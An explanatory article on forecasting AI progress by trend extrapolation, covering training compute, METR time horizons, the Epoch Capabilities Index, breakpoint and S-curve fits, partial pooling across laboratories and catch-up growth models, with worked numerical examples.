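# Extrapolating AI compute, capability and adoption trends across laboratories and countries

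## What is being extrapolated, and to where

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by assuming that its measured growth rate also holds outside the measurements. In artificial intelligence, the quantity may be the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, or the revenue of the company that sells it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review, for the research organization RAND, of the main ways of forecasting AI. It lists extrapolation's basis in observable data as a strength and its assumption of continuity as a weakness, since extending a trend cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Forecasters often also assume, usually with less comment, that a rate from one laboratory or country applies to another.

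Several kinds of decision depend on such forecasts. A company that orders chips and data centers is betting on demand some years away. Sarma and colleagues treat the AI spending of the largest technology firms as an implicit forecast, but note that firms could also spend this much out of fear of falling behind a competitor. Lawmakers who set requirements for models above a certain amount of training compute have to choose the threshold. If the training compute of the largest models grows fivefold a year, it will pass a threshold set at ten times today's record in about 17 months. Governments that restrict chip exports want to know how much computing power a rival country would have with and without the restriction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each tied stricter safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities, so developers also need some idea of how long they have to prepare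 for them.

### Compute, capability, adoption and revenue

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates it for individual models and publishes a database of more than 3,200 systems. As of September 2026, the largest known training run in that database was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

Installed compute is the stock of AI chips that a laboratory or country can use. The usual units are gigawatts of power and H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, and estimates that the largest known one, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. Installed compute and training compute can grow at different rates,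 because a laboratory also uses its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

Capability is harder to put on a scale. Any single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) stops being informative once models score near the top, which Epoch AI says tends to happen within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so a model earns a higher score by doing well on harder benchmarks. It can also compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

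The other main capability series is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley. METR keeps a running list of results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by timing people, and then run the model six times on each task. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

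Adoption series measure the number of users, or the share of people or firms that use AI, and come largely from surveys; Epoch AI publishes one. Epoch AI also collects revenue figures, which come from companies and from journalists with sources inside them. Headline figures are usually annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. For a growing company, the run rate is well above the revenue booked over the year. If monthly sales grow 10% a month and reach $1 billion in December, the run rate is $12 billion, but revenue for the year is about $7.5 billion.

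Many of these series cover only the frontier, meaning the best or largest models at a given date under a stated rule, such as the running top 1 or top 10. The estimated growth rate depends on that rule. In Epoch AI's table of notable models, the record for training compute rose from 3.1×10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, May 2020) to 5.0×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4, July 2025), or about 4.2x a year. Epoch AI's own estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is roughly 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

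### Growth on a logarithmic scale

A quantity that starts at y₀ and is multiplied by g every year reaches y₀·gᵗ after t years. On an ordinary chart, its curve looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic chart, equal multiplications have equal height, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and the curve becomes a straight line. Most extrapolations assume that the slope of this line will stay the same.

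Authors report slopes either as a yearly growth factor or as a doubling time. The conversion is

factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days).

METR (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% time horizon, depending on where the series begins: 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These correspond to growth of 3.6x, 6.9x and 17x a year. Over two more years, the slowest rate would multiply the horizon by 13 and the fastest by almost 300. METR also rounds 196 days to seven months, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that uses the rounded figure, gets 3.3x a year instead of 3.6x. By the same conversion, training compute that grows 5x a year doubles every 157 days.

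The choice of slope can move a forecast by years. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that AI agents could carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if the longer-run trend held, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persisted. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows 10x a year. Faisal's figures are second-hand, from The Information, but they are much closer to the faster trend.

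ECI does not fit this scheme because its scale has no natural zero. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI chose to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 (at its medium setting) 150. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, and a doubling time for ECI would be meaningless. Its slope is measured in points per year. Whether a ten-point gain represents the same improvement at the low and high ends of the scale depends on the statistical model behind the index. *General capability*, another forum post, compares this difficulty to the spacing of IQ scores.

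### A later period, another laboratory, another country

A transfer applies a slope, a level or a lag from one setting to another, most commonly to a later period. Transfer to a later period works as long as the regime lasts, meaning that the causes of growth stay the same. At Anthropic, those causes may have changed recently. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal research. It found that scores on Anthropic's own version of ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. A forecast that extended the earlier slope over that period would have predicted about half of the gain. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and rules out faster growth in training compute, which would make this a change of regime. The public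 cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's study covers only Anthropic, so using it to estimate the speed-up at OpenAI or Google means extrapolating to another laboratory. The same problem is less obvious in a frontier series. The record for time horizon has passed back and forth between OpenAI and Anthropic, so its trend may not match either company's. Catching up also distorts a company's growth rate, because a follower can take customers from the leader as well as find new ones, while the leader can only find new ones. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* attributes the apparent acceleration in frontier AI revenue to Anthropic and suggests that Anthropic, having caught up with OpenAI, might now slow to the growth rate of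 the whole field.

Forecasts for other countries often have to use American trends, because the best data are American. Epoch AI estimates the chips in use at five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI), all American-owned. METR added Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to its log of published results in November 2025, and then added only American models up to its May 2026 entry. A country is also a different kind of unit from a laboratory. Its installed compute is the total held by everyone who owns chips there, so growth can speed up when new firms enter the market, even if no existing firm grows faster. Its capability frontier is the level reached by its best model, so one good laboratory can set it.

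### Slope, level and lag

A forecaster may carry over a slope, a level (the value that a series has reached), or a lag (the time between the leader's reaching a level and the follower's reaching the same one). An example with two invented laboratories shows how much the forecast depends on this choice. The numbers are the training compute of each laboratory's largest model, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

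| End of year | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | no model |
| 2023 | 2 | no model |
| 2024 | 4 | no model |
| 2025 | 16 | 1 |
| 2026 | 64 | 2 |

A doubled its compute each year until 2024 and has quadrupled it each year since. B has doubled its compute once, from 1 to 2, and reached each level exactly three years after A. The following four forecasts of B's largest model at the end of 2028 all use the same table.

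| Carried over from A | Calculation | Forecast for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; B keeps doubling | 2 × 2² | 8 |
| The three-year lag | A's figure for 2025 | 16 |
| The current slope, 4x a year | 2 × 4² | 32 |
| The current level | A's figure for 2026 | 64 |

The level forecast is the weakest of these because a level has no date attached. The forecaster has to choose one, and choosing 2028 implicitly shortens the lag from three years to two. The lag forecast has the practical advantage that it can be made from A's existing record up to 2029. After that, the forecaster has to forecast A as well.

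The slope and lag forecasts differ here only because A's growth rate changed. If A had quadrupled every year from the start, a follower that also quadrupled would stay the same number of years behind, and the two forecasts would match. Instead, the lag forecast has B repeat A's last slow year before speeding up, while the slope forecast has B speed up at once. Which is right depends on why A sped up. If a better chip came on the market, B can buy it too, and the slope is the better guide. If investors gave A more money after its product succeeded, B may have to reach that stage first, and the lag is the better guide. The table doesn't show why A sped up. Whether B is falling behind also depends on the measure, because A's lead grew from 16-fold in 2025 to 32-fold in 2026 but was three years in both.

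Real data also show similar slopes at different levels, although the best-documented case compares kinds of work, not laboratories. When METR measured time horizons in domains other than software, it found similar exponential trends but very different absolute lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. This suggests that a forecaster could apply the slope from one domain to another but would have to measure the level separately. Tasks that require judgment seem to have some of the shortest horizons. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

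In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that even the slope carries over to real work. Using data OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI, he argues that tasks there are messier and the horizons far shorter. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and he had little comparable data from Anthropic. But unlike a comparison between two sets of test tasks, his tests the slope on the kind of work that most forecasts are about.

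## Fitting a growth curve and choosing where it starts

METR calculated all three of its doubling times for the time horizon by linear regression on a logarithmic scale. The forecaster still has to decide which AI models to include, what shape of curve to fit and when the data should begin.

### Which models count

The most common rule is the running top 1, which includes a model only if it beat every earlier model when it came out. METR's January 2026 table lists 14 models measured on its current tasks and marks 11 as state of the art. A running top 10 includes more models, so one odd result affects the fit less. A fit to all models also includes small, cheap ones, so its slope falls if developers start releasing more of those, even if the best models keep improving at the same rate.

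A model whose score came out too high by chance is more likely to set a record, so records are partly luck. A cluster of releases can also look like a burst of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for such effects by preparing its data in four ways: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available on each day, and the same daily series with straight lines drawn between records. Its main conclusions hold in all four. These checks can't account for models that nobody measured. METR warns that its list does not include all of the most capable models, and *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, complains that METR adds a model only when it expects the model to push the frontier.

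For Anthropic, the choice of models affects whether the growth curve changes slope at all. METR's figure of 1.9 for the company's recent speed-up includes models that Anthropic has not released. The technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR attributes the difference to the unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, says that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors.) The distinction matters a great deal for a forecast, because a steeper slope would add to the gain every year instead of just once.

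### The regression

Let hᵢ be the time horizon of model i and tᵢ its release date in days. The regression equation is

log₂ hᵢ = a + b·tᵢ + eᵢ

where a sets the height of the line, b is the number of doublings per day, and eᵢ is the model's distance from the line. Least squares chooses a and b so that the squared distances add up to as little as possible. The doubling time is 1/b. Because the distances are in logs, a model at twice the line's value counts as much as one at half of it, whether the line stands at five minutes or five hours.

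Seven record-setting horizons from METR's January figures are enough for an example.

| Model | Released | Measured horizon (minutes) | Fitted line (minutes) | Measured ÷ fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 67 | 0.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 87 | 1.4 |
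| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 159 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 284 | 1.1 |

The slope is 0.00765 doublings a day, or one doubling every 131 days, the same as METR's fit to its fuller set of models since 2023. The extended line reaches about 33 hours in late November 2026, a year after the last model.

### What the prediction interval covers

The 95% prediction interval for a new model released on day t* is, still in doublings,

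a + b·t* ± q·s·√(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here n is the number of models, t̄ is their average release date, and s is their typical distance from the line. The multiplier q comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.57 for seven models. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new model and 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope, and it grows as the forecast moves away from the data. In the example, s is 0.96 doublings and the interval extends 3.4 doublings either way, from about 3 hours to about 350.

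Even this wide interval depends on the true trend being a straight line and on models scattering around it independently. If the trend is a curve, adding more models gives a more precise estimate of the wrong line. The last column of the table hints at a curve, since the measured values are above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as they would be if the trend bent upward. The line still accounts for 91% of the variation in the logged horizons, but that is weak evidence that the trend is straight, because a straight line fits almost any steadily rising series well.

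METR builds its intervals by bootstrap, refitting the model many times on randomly redrawn data and taking the range of the results. It redraws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual attempts (METR, 2026). For the doubling time since 2023, this gives an interval of 107 to 161 days. Every refit assumes a straight line, and the interval shows how much the slope might have differed had METR picked other tasks of the same sort.

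There is a second curve underneath, because each horizon is itself an estimate. METR models the chance that a model completes a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The shape has odd effects. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, a better record than its real one, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had been forcing the curve to be shallow, which pushed the 50% point outward. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Most of these alternatives fall inside the published intervals, but only because the intervals are so wide.

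### Searching for a breakpoint

A regression can include a change of slope through one more term:

log₂ hᵢ = a + b·tᵢ + c·max(0, tᵢ − τ) + eᵢ

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c after it. The usual way to find τ is to fit the equation for every possible date and keep the one with the smallest squared error. For the seven models in the table, that date is 6 March 2024. The horizon barely grows before it and doubles every 90 days after it. Adding the break reduces the sum of squared errors from 4.60 to 0.68. Extended to November 2026, the broken line reaches 124 hours, nearly four times the straight line's value. If we treat the date of the break as known, the five models after it give a prediction interval of 19 to 800 hours.

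Some drop in error was certain, because extra parameters always improve the fit to the data at hand. Information criteria therefore add a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + k·ln n

where SSE is the sum of squared errors and k the number of fitted parameters, and lower values are better. The straight line has two parameters and scores 1.0. The broken line has four, counting the date of the break, and scores −8.6, so it wins easily. But statisticians derived BIC for large samples. The corrected Akaike criterion (AICc), which charges much more for each parameter when data are scarce, gives 11 for the straight line and 54 for the broken one. Seven models are too few to establish a break, and this one has only two models before it.

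### How the starting date changes the forecast

Starting the data later amounts to choosing a breakpoint by hand and discarding everything before it. METR does this twice in its January table. The last column below shows what the 320 minutes measured for Claude Opus 4.5 would grow to in one year at each of the table's doubling times.

| Models released since | Doubling time (days) | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
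|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 3.6x | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 6.9x | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 17x | 93 hours |

These forecasts start from the last measured value, whereas the 33 and 124 hours in the worked example start from the fitted line. The difference is largest for the steep slope, because the line fitted to models since 2024 was already at about 450 minutes when Opus 4.5, measured at 320 minutes, came out. METR's interval for that measurement is 170 to 729 minutes, which gives a range of 20 to 84 hours a year later at the middle growth rate. Uncertainty about the starting value in November 2025 matters almost as much as uncertainty about the slope.

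Forecasters have mostly had to pick a starting date on other grounds. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes a forecast for software engineering made in early 2026. The slope since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, the researcher already thought the forecasts were "much too conservative". *METR Time Horizons*, by contrast, attributes the fast slope to rapid scaling of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers). It expects a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

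The units may also explain part of the fast slope. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A fit that begins in 2024 starts in the flat stretch, with GPT-4o at 5 minutes. If the worked example uses only its last four models, all at an hour or more, the doubling time is 120 days instead of 90. This slower growth is what one would expect if Fithian is right, though it is based on only nine months of data.

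### Measurements since January

The slopes still differ after more data were added. Poleg, whose website charts METR's results file, reports that with models up to April 2026, METR's fitted doubling time is about 188 days for the whole series and about 129 days since 2023. Both are within nine days of the January values.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the three slopes predicted horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours. METR's estimate was 12 hours, closest to the fastest slope's prediction, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours and so includes all three. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be a statistical artifact. In a METR note (2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors had already written that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.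 *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* raises a similar problem with short windows. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models are 15 months apart and, in the post's view, obviously different in ability.

The older task suite could not have settled the question in any case. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated. Even the slowest of the three slopes reaches 19 hours by November, and METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

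The newest measurement is the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which adds tasks far longer than those in the old suite. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continues on tasks whose results a computer can check. Faisal relays a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which falls between the slopes since 2023 and since 2024 and would raise a 320-minute horizon to 53 hours in a year. He also relays a horizon of about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, it is closest to the 37 hours predicted by the slope since 2023. Both figures come without intervals and rest on a different set of tasks. Opus 4.5's starting horizon is also uncertain. If it was between 170 and 729 minutes, reaching 40 hours a year later implies a doubling time between 96 and 212 days. That range includes METR's two slower slopes and nearly reaches the fastest.

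### Testing curves on data they have not seen

Another way to choose between curves is cross-validation, which fits each curve to part of the data and scores it on the rest. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI used a form that resembles real forecasting. It fitted each curve to all the AI models released up to a certain date and recorded the error of the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one observation to the training data and repeated the process.

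Epoch AI compared eight curves by fitting them to four measures of capability. The first curve was a single straight line, and the second added one breakpoint if BIC favored it. The third fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and to all other models. Four more curves accelerated smoothly, and the last was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. The four measures were ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

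On the first three measures, the study found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onward. The separate lines predicted best overall, but several of the smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well. In the separate-lines fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI tested the rankings by dropping observations and checking whether another curve then ranked first, and it concluded that the data cannot determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line was best, but that index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss a break.

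This is better evidence than a comparison of how well curves fit past data, and the agreement of three measures is hard to attribute to noise in METR's tasks. But all the test periods fall in 2024 or later, so each measure mainly records the same event, the arrival of reasoning models. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have known to fit a separate line to those models. Six months is also a short test for curves that diverge later. Epoch AI adds that the three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works well. AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

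METR had earlier found that an exponential fitted data from models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola did. That comparison covered only the first few months of reasoning models and used a single growth rate for the whole period, so it does not contradict Epoch AI's finding that the rate later rose.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the time-horizon data are also compatible with a slowdown. They used METR's older results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and first fitted a single S-shaped curve:

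h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point at half its ceiling, and then levels off. METR's original paper placed the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote.

Their main model multiplies two such curves:

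h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

The term b is the ability of the base model, and r is the contribution of reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points at 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from base models were slowing when reasoning took over, and growth will slow again unless something new replaces reasoning. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens afterward.

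The paper also proves that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection. The slope of this simplified product on a logarithmic scale can only fall, because each S-curve's growth rate declines toward zero from the start. The theorem therefore cannot explain the acceleration that Epoch AI found, but the fitted model can because its reasoning term switches on in 2024.

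The evidence for the S-curves is a table of mean squared errors: 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues say that these results are in-sample, meaning that they scored the curves on the same data they had fitted them to. They also note that their models have more parameters and that the comparison is not fair, because METR minimized errors in logs while the single S-curve minimizes errors in the horizons themselves. Errors in the horizons come mostly from a few large, recent values. In the same table, a version of the two-part model with exponential components has an error of 2,875, over eight times that of METR's plain exponential, even though it reduces to the plain exponential as γ₂ goes to zero. Since the two-part version is more flexible, its much larger error must come from the fitting method and not from the curve's shape.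 Ge and colleagues present their work as a plausible alternative that exposes the fragility of exponential forecasts, not as a rigorous forecast.

METR objects to S-curves in general, though not in reply to this paper, because the growth of the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing. It also says that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The single S-curve is an example. On the older task suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes that July. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point in June, so the ceiling is near 200 minutes. METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, and even the lower end of the interval, 5 hours, was above that ceiling. The newer task suite gives somewhat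 higher values for some models, but not nearly enough to raise the ceiling to 12 hours.

The two-part model has been tested over a shorter period, since it departs from METR's exponential only after July 2026. The continued growth reported in November counts against it, though a slowdown would still be hard to see a few months after an inflection. A component at or past its inflection can at most double again, so the whole model allows less than a fourfold rise after June 2026. A rise that large would rule out the fitted curve, but not a plateau at some higher level.

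## Methods for carrying a trend to another laboratory or country

The fits above each use a single series with at least a handful of points. Forecasters can also fit a slope to a laboratory with only three released models, but one unusually large model can double that slope. They can make the estimate more stable by including data from laboratories with longer records, if they can judge how similar the laboratories are.

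### Separate, common and partly pooled slopes

Let yᵢₜ be the base-10 logarithm of laboratory i's training compute at time t, in years. A slope of 1 then means tenfold growth a year, or one order of magnitude. Each laboratory has its own line,

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢ·t + eᵢₜ

and the question is what to assume about the slopes bᵢ. Fitting each laboratory separately assumes no similarity at all, and a short record can then produce almost any slope. Giving all laboratories one common slope, while leaving their levels aᵢ free, uses all the data. But if one laboratory really does grow faster than the rest, its forecast will be too low, and more data from the others won't correct it.

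Partial pooling is a compromise. It assumes that the true slopes differ but cluster around a mean b̄ with standard deviation v. If a laboratory's own data give a slope b̂ with standard error s, and both kinds of variation are roughly normal, the best estimate is a weighted average:

pooled slope = w·b̂ + (1 − w)·b̄, where w = v² / (v² + s²)

Statisticians call this pull toward the mean "shrinkage". It is strongest when the laboratory's own slope is noisy or when laboratories grow at similar rates.

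Suppose that a new laboratory's compute has grown by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, with a standard error of 0.3, and that the mean at other laboratories is 0.6. If v, the standard deviation of growth rates across laboratories, is 0.1, then the weight on the new laboratory's own trend is w = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, and the pooled slope is 0.63. Pooling lowers the growth forecast from 7.9x to 4.3x a year, or from about 500-fold to 78-fold over three years.

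| Spread of true slopes (v) | Weight on the laboratory's own slope (w) | Pooled slope | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (common slope) | 0 | 0.60 | 4.0x |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 4.3x |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.6x |
| Unlimited (separate slopes) | 1 | 0.90 | 7.9x |

Pooling also narrows the uncertainty. The 95% range is 2x to 31x a year from the laboratory's own data alone, and 2.8x to 6.5x after pooling with v = 0.1, if we treat b̄ and v as known.

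In practice the forecaster has to estimate v, which is hard with few laboratories. Suppose five established laboratories have measured slopes of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.12. The variance of these slopes is 0.025, of which measurement error accounts for 0.12², or about 0.014. That leaves about 0.011, and its square root gives a v of about 0.1. But with only five slopes, the 95% interval for v runs from zero to about 0.44, and the new laboratory's forecast could be anywhere from 4.0x to 6.4x a year. Real data are no more plentiful, since Epoch AI's estimates of chips in use cover only five developers.

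The formula also assumes that nothing known in advance sets the new laboratory apart. If export controls limit its chip purchases, the mean of five American companies is the wrong value to shrink toward. A forecaster could give each country its own mean, but would then have even fewer laboratories from which to estimate each one. Adoption models that cover several countries have the same problem, with countries in place of laboratories. Laboratories that buy the same chips are also not independent, because a shortage would slow all of them at once, so averaging over them would not cancel out its effect.

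### Growth while catching up

Whether a laboratory is behind the leader is something a forecaster often does know in advance. Let L be the logarithm of the leader's level and F the follower's. A simple catch-up model is

follower's growth = g + k·(L − F)

where g is the leader's growth rate and k sets how fast the gap closes. The gap then shrinks exponentially, from D₀ at the start to D₀·e^(−kt) after t years, and the follower's growth declines toward g.

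In this example, the leader's compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude (about 4x) a year, and the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute. With k at 0.5, the first four years are as follows.

| Year | Leader's lead at the start | Follower's growth (orders of magnitude) | Follower's growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 0.99 | 9.9x |
| 2 | 4.0-fold | 0.84 | 6.9x |
| 3 | 2.3-fold | 0.74 | 5.6x |
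| 4 | 1.7-fold | 0.69 | 4.9x |

A forecaster who measures the follower over the first two years gets an average slope of 0.92. Extending that slope for two more years predicts 68-fold growth, but the model gives 27-fold. The extrapolation also predicts that the follower will overtake the leader after about 14 months, which never happens in the model. This method always overestimates the follower's growth, because the measured slope includes growth from closing a gap that has since become smaller. Todd's suggestion that Anthropic's revenue growth might slow follows the same reasoning.

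Pooling slopes across laboratories doesn't remove the bias from catch-up growth. If the other laboratories in the sample are also catching up, their mean slope is too high as well. If they are all leaders, shrinking the follower's slope toward their mean can understate its growth while a gap remains. It would be better to estimate the effect of the gap on each slope first, subtract it, and pool the remainders. For countries, multiplying a published lag in years by the leader's slope gives the gap in orders of magnitude.

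A harder problem is that a follower may never reach parity. Suppose that the gap closes faster, with k at 1.17, but only until the leader has twice the follower's compute. After one year, this follower's compute differs from that of the follower in the table by less than 25%, and after two years the two are equal. They would be hard to tell apart with two years of noisy data, even though the follower in the table will approach parity and this one will never get past half the leader's compute.

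### Scaling laws across model families

Another way to compare laboratories is to relate capability to training compute instead of time. Researchers usually fit these relationships, called scaling laws, within one model family, a set of models that a developer trains in much the same way at several sizes. But a family often has only three to five models, and the coefficients fitted to it don't apply to other developers' families.

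Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a law that covers many families at once. For a model m from family f, it is

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E) = β·S + α

Both equations are approximate. C is the model's training compute, S is a short list of its capability scores, and E is its error rate on some task. σ⁻¹ maps error rates from the range 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. Only θ and ν have the subscript f, so model families may differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities, but two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on a task, whoever built them.

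The law also assumes that results on standard benchmarks are weighted sums of the same capabilities, so researchers can calculate S from a model's published scores. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families. One capability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and three accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the main capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They could therefore express any model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it, which puts models from different developers on one scale.

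For their main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, 8.4×10^22 FLOP, and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. The predictions were much more accurate than those from compute alone, even on tasks that other researchers had called unpredictable. The law also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent when fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5. In May 2024, they preregistered their fitted curves, which extrapolated well to 20 models they collected by September.

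These are strong tests of the shared capabilities, but they don't forecast models that don't exist yet. The law predicts a new model's score on a hard task from its scores on easier ones, so someone has to train the model and test it on the easier tasks first. To predict a future model's score, a forecaster also needs the model's compute and its family's two efficiency terms.

*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) assumes a common slope: model size and the amount of training data affect each skill equally in every family, and families differ only by a constant. One model is enough to estimate a new family's constant, whereas estimating a separate slope would take at least two. Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks by using only the smallest model in a family to predict the larger ones' scores. Its errors were often lower than those of the alternatives,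 which included a law with no family differences. On some benchmarks, a version without family constants did nearly as well, so a forecast there would need no data from the new family.

Several of the same researchers later moved to partial pooling. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) treated the family constants as draws from a normal distribution, so that estimates for families with few models rely partly on data from the other families. This matters because their data have 285 models in 170 families. When they withheld the larger models of several families, nearly all of the 95% prediction intervals for those models' scores contained the true value. All families still share the same slopes, and they leave family-specific slopes to future work. They argue that the separate coefficients of Ruan and colleagues' law lead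 to a poor fit and weak predictions.

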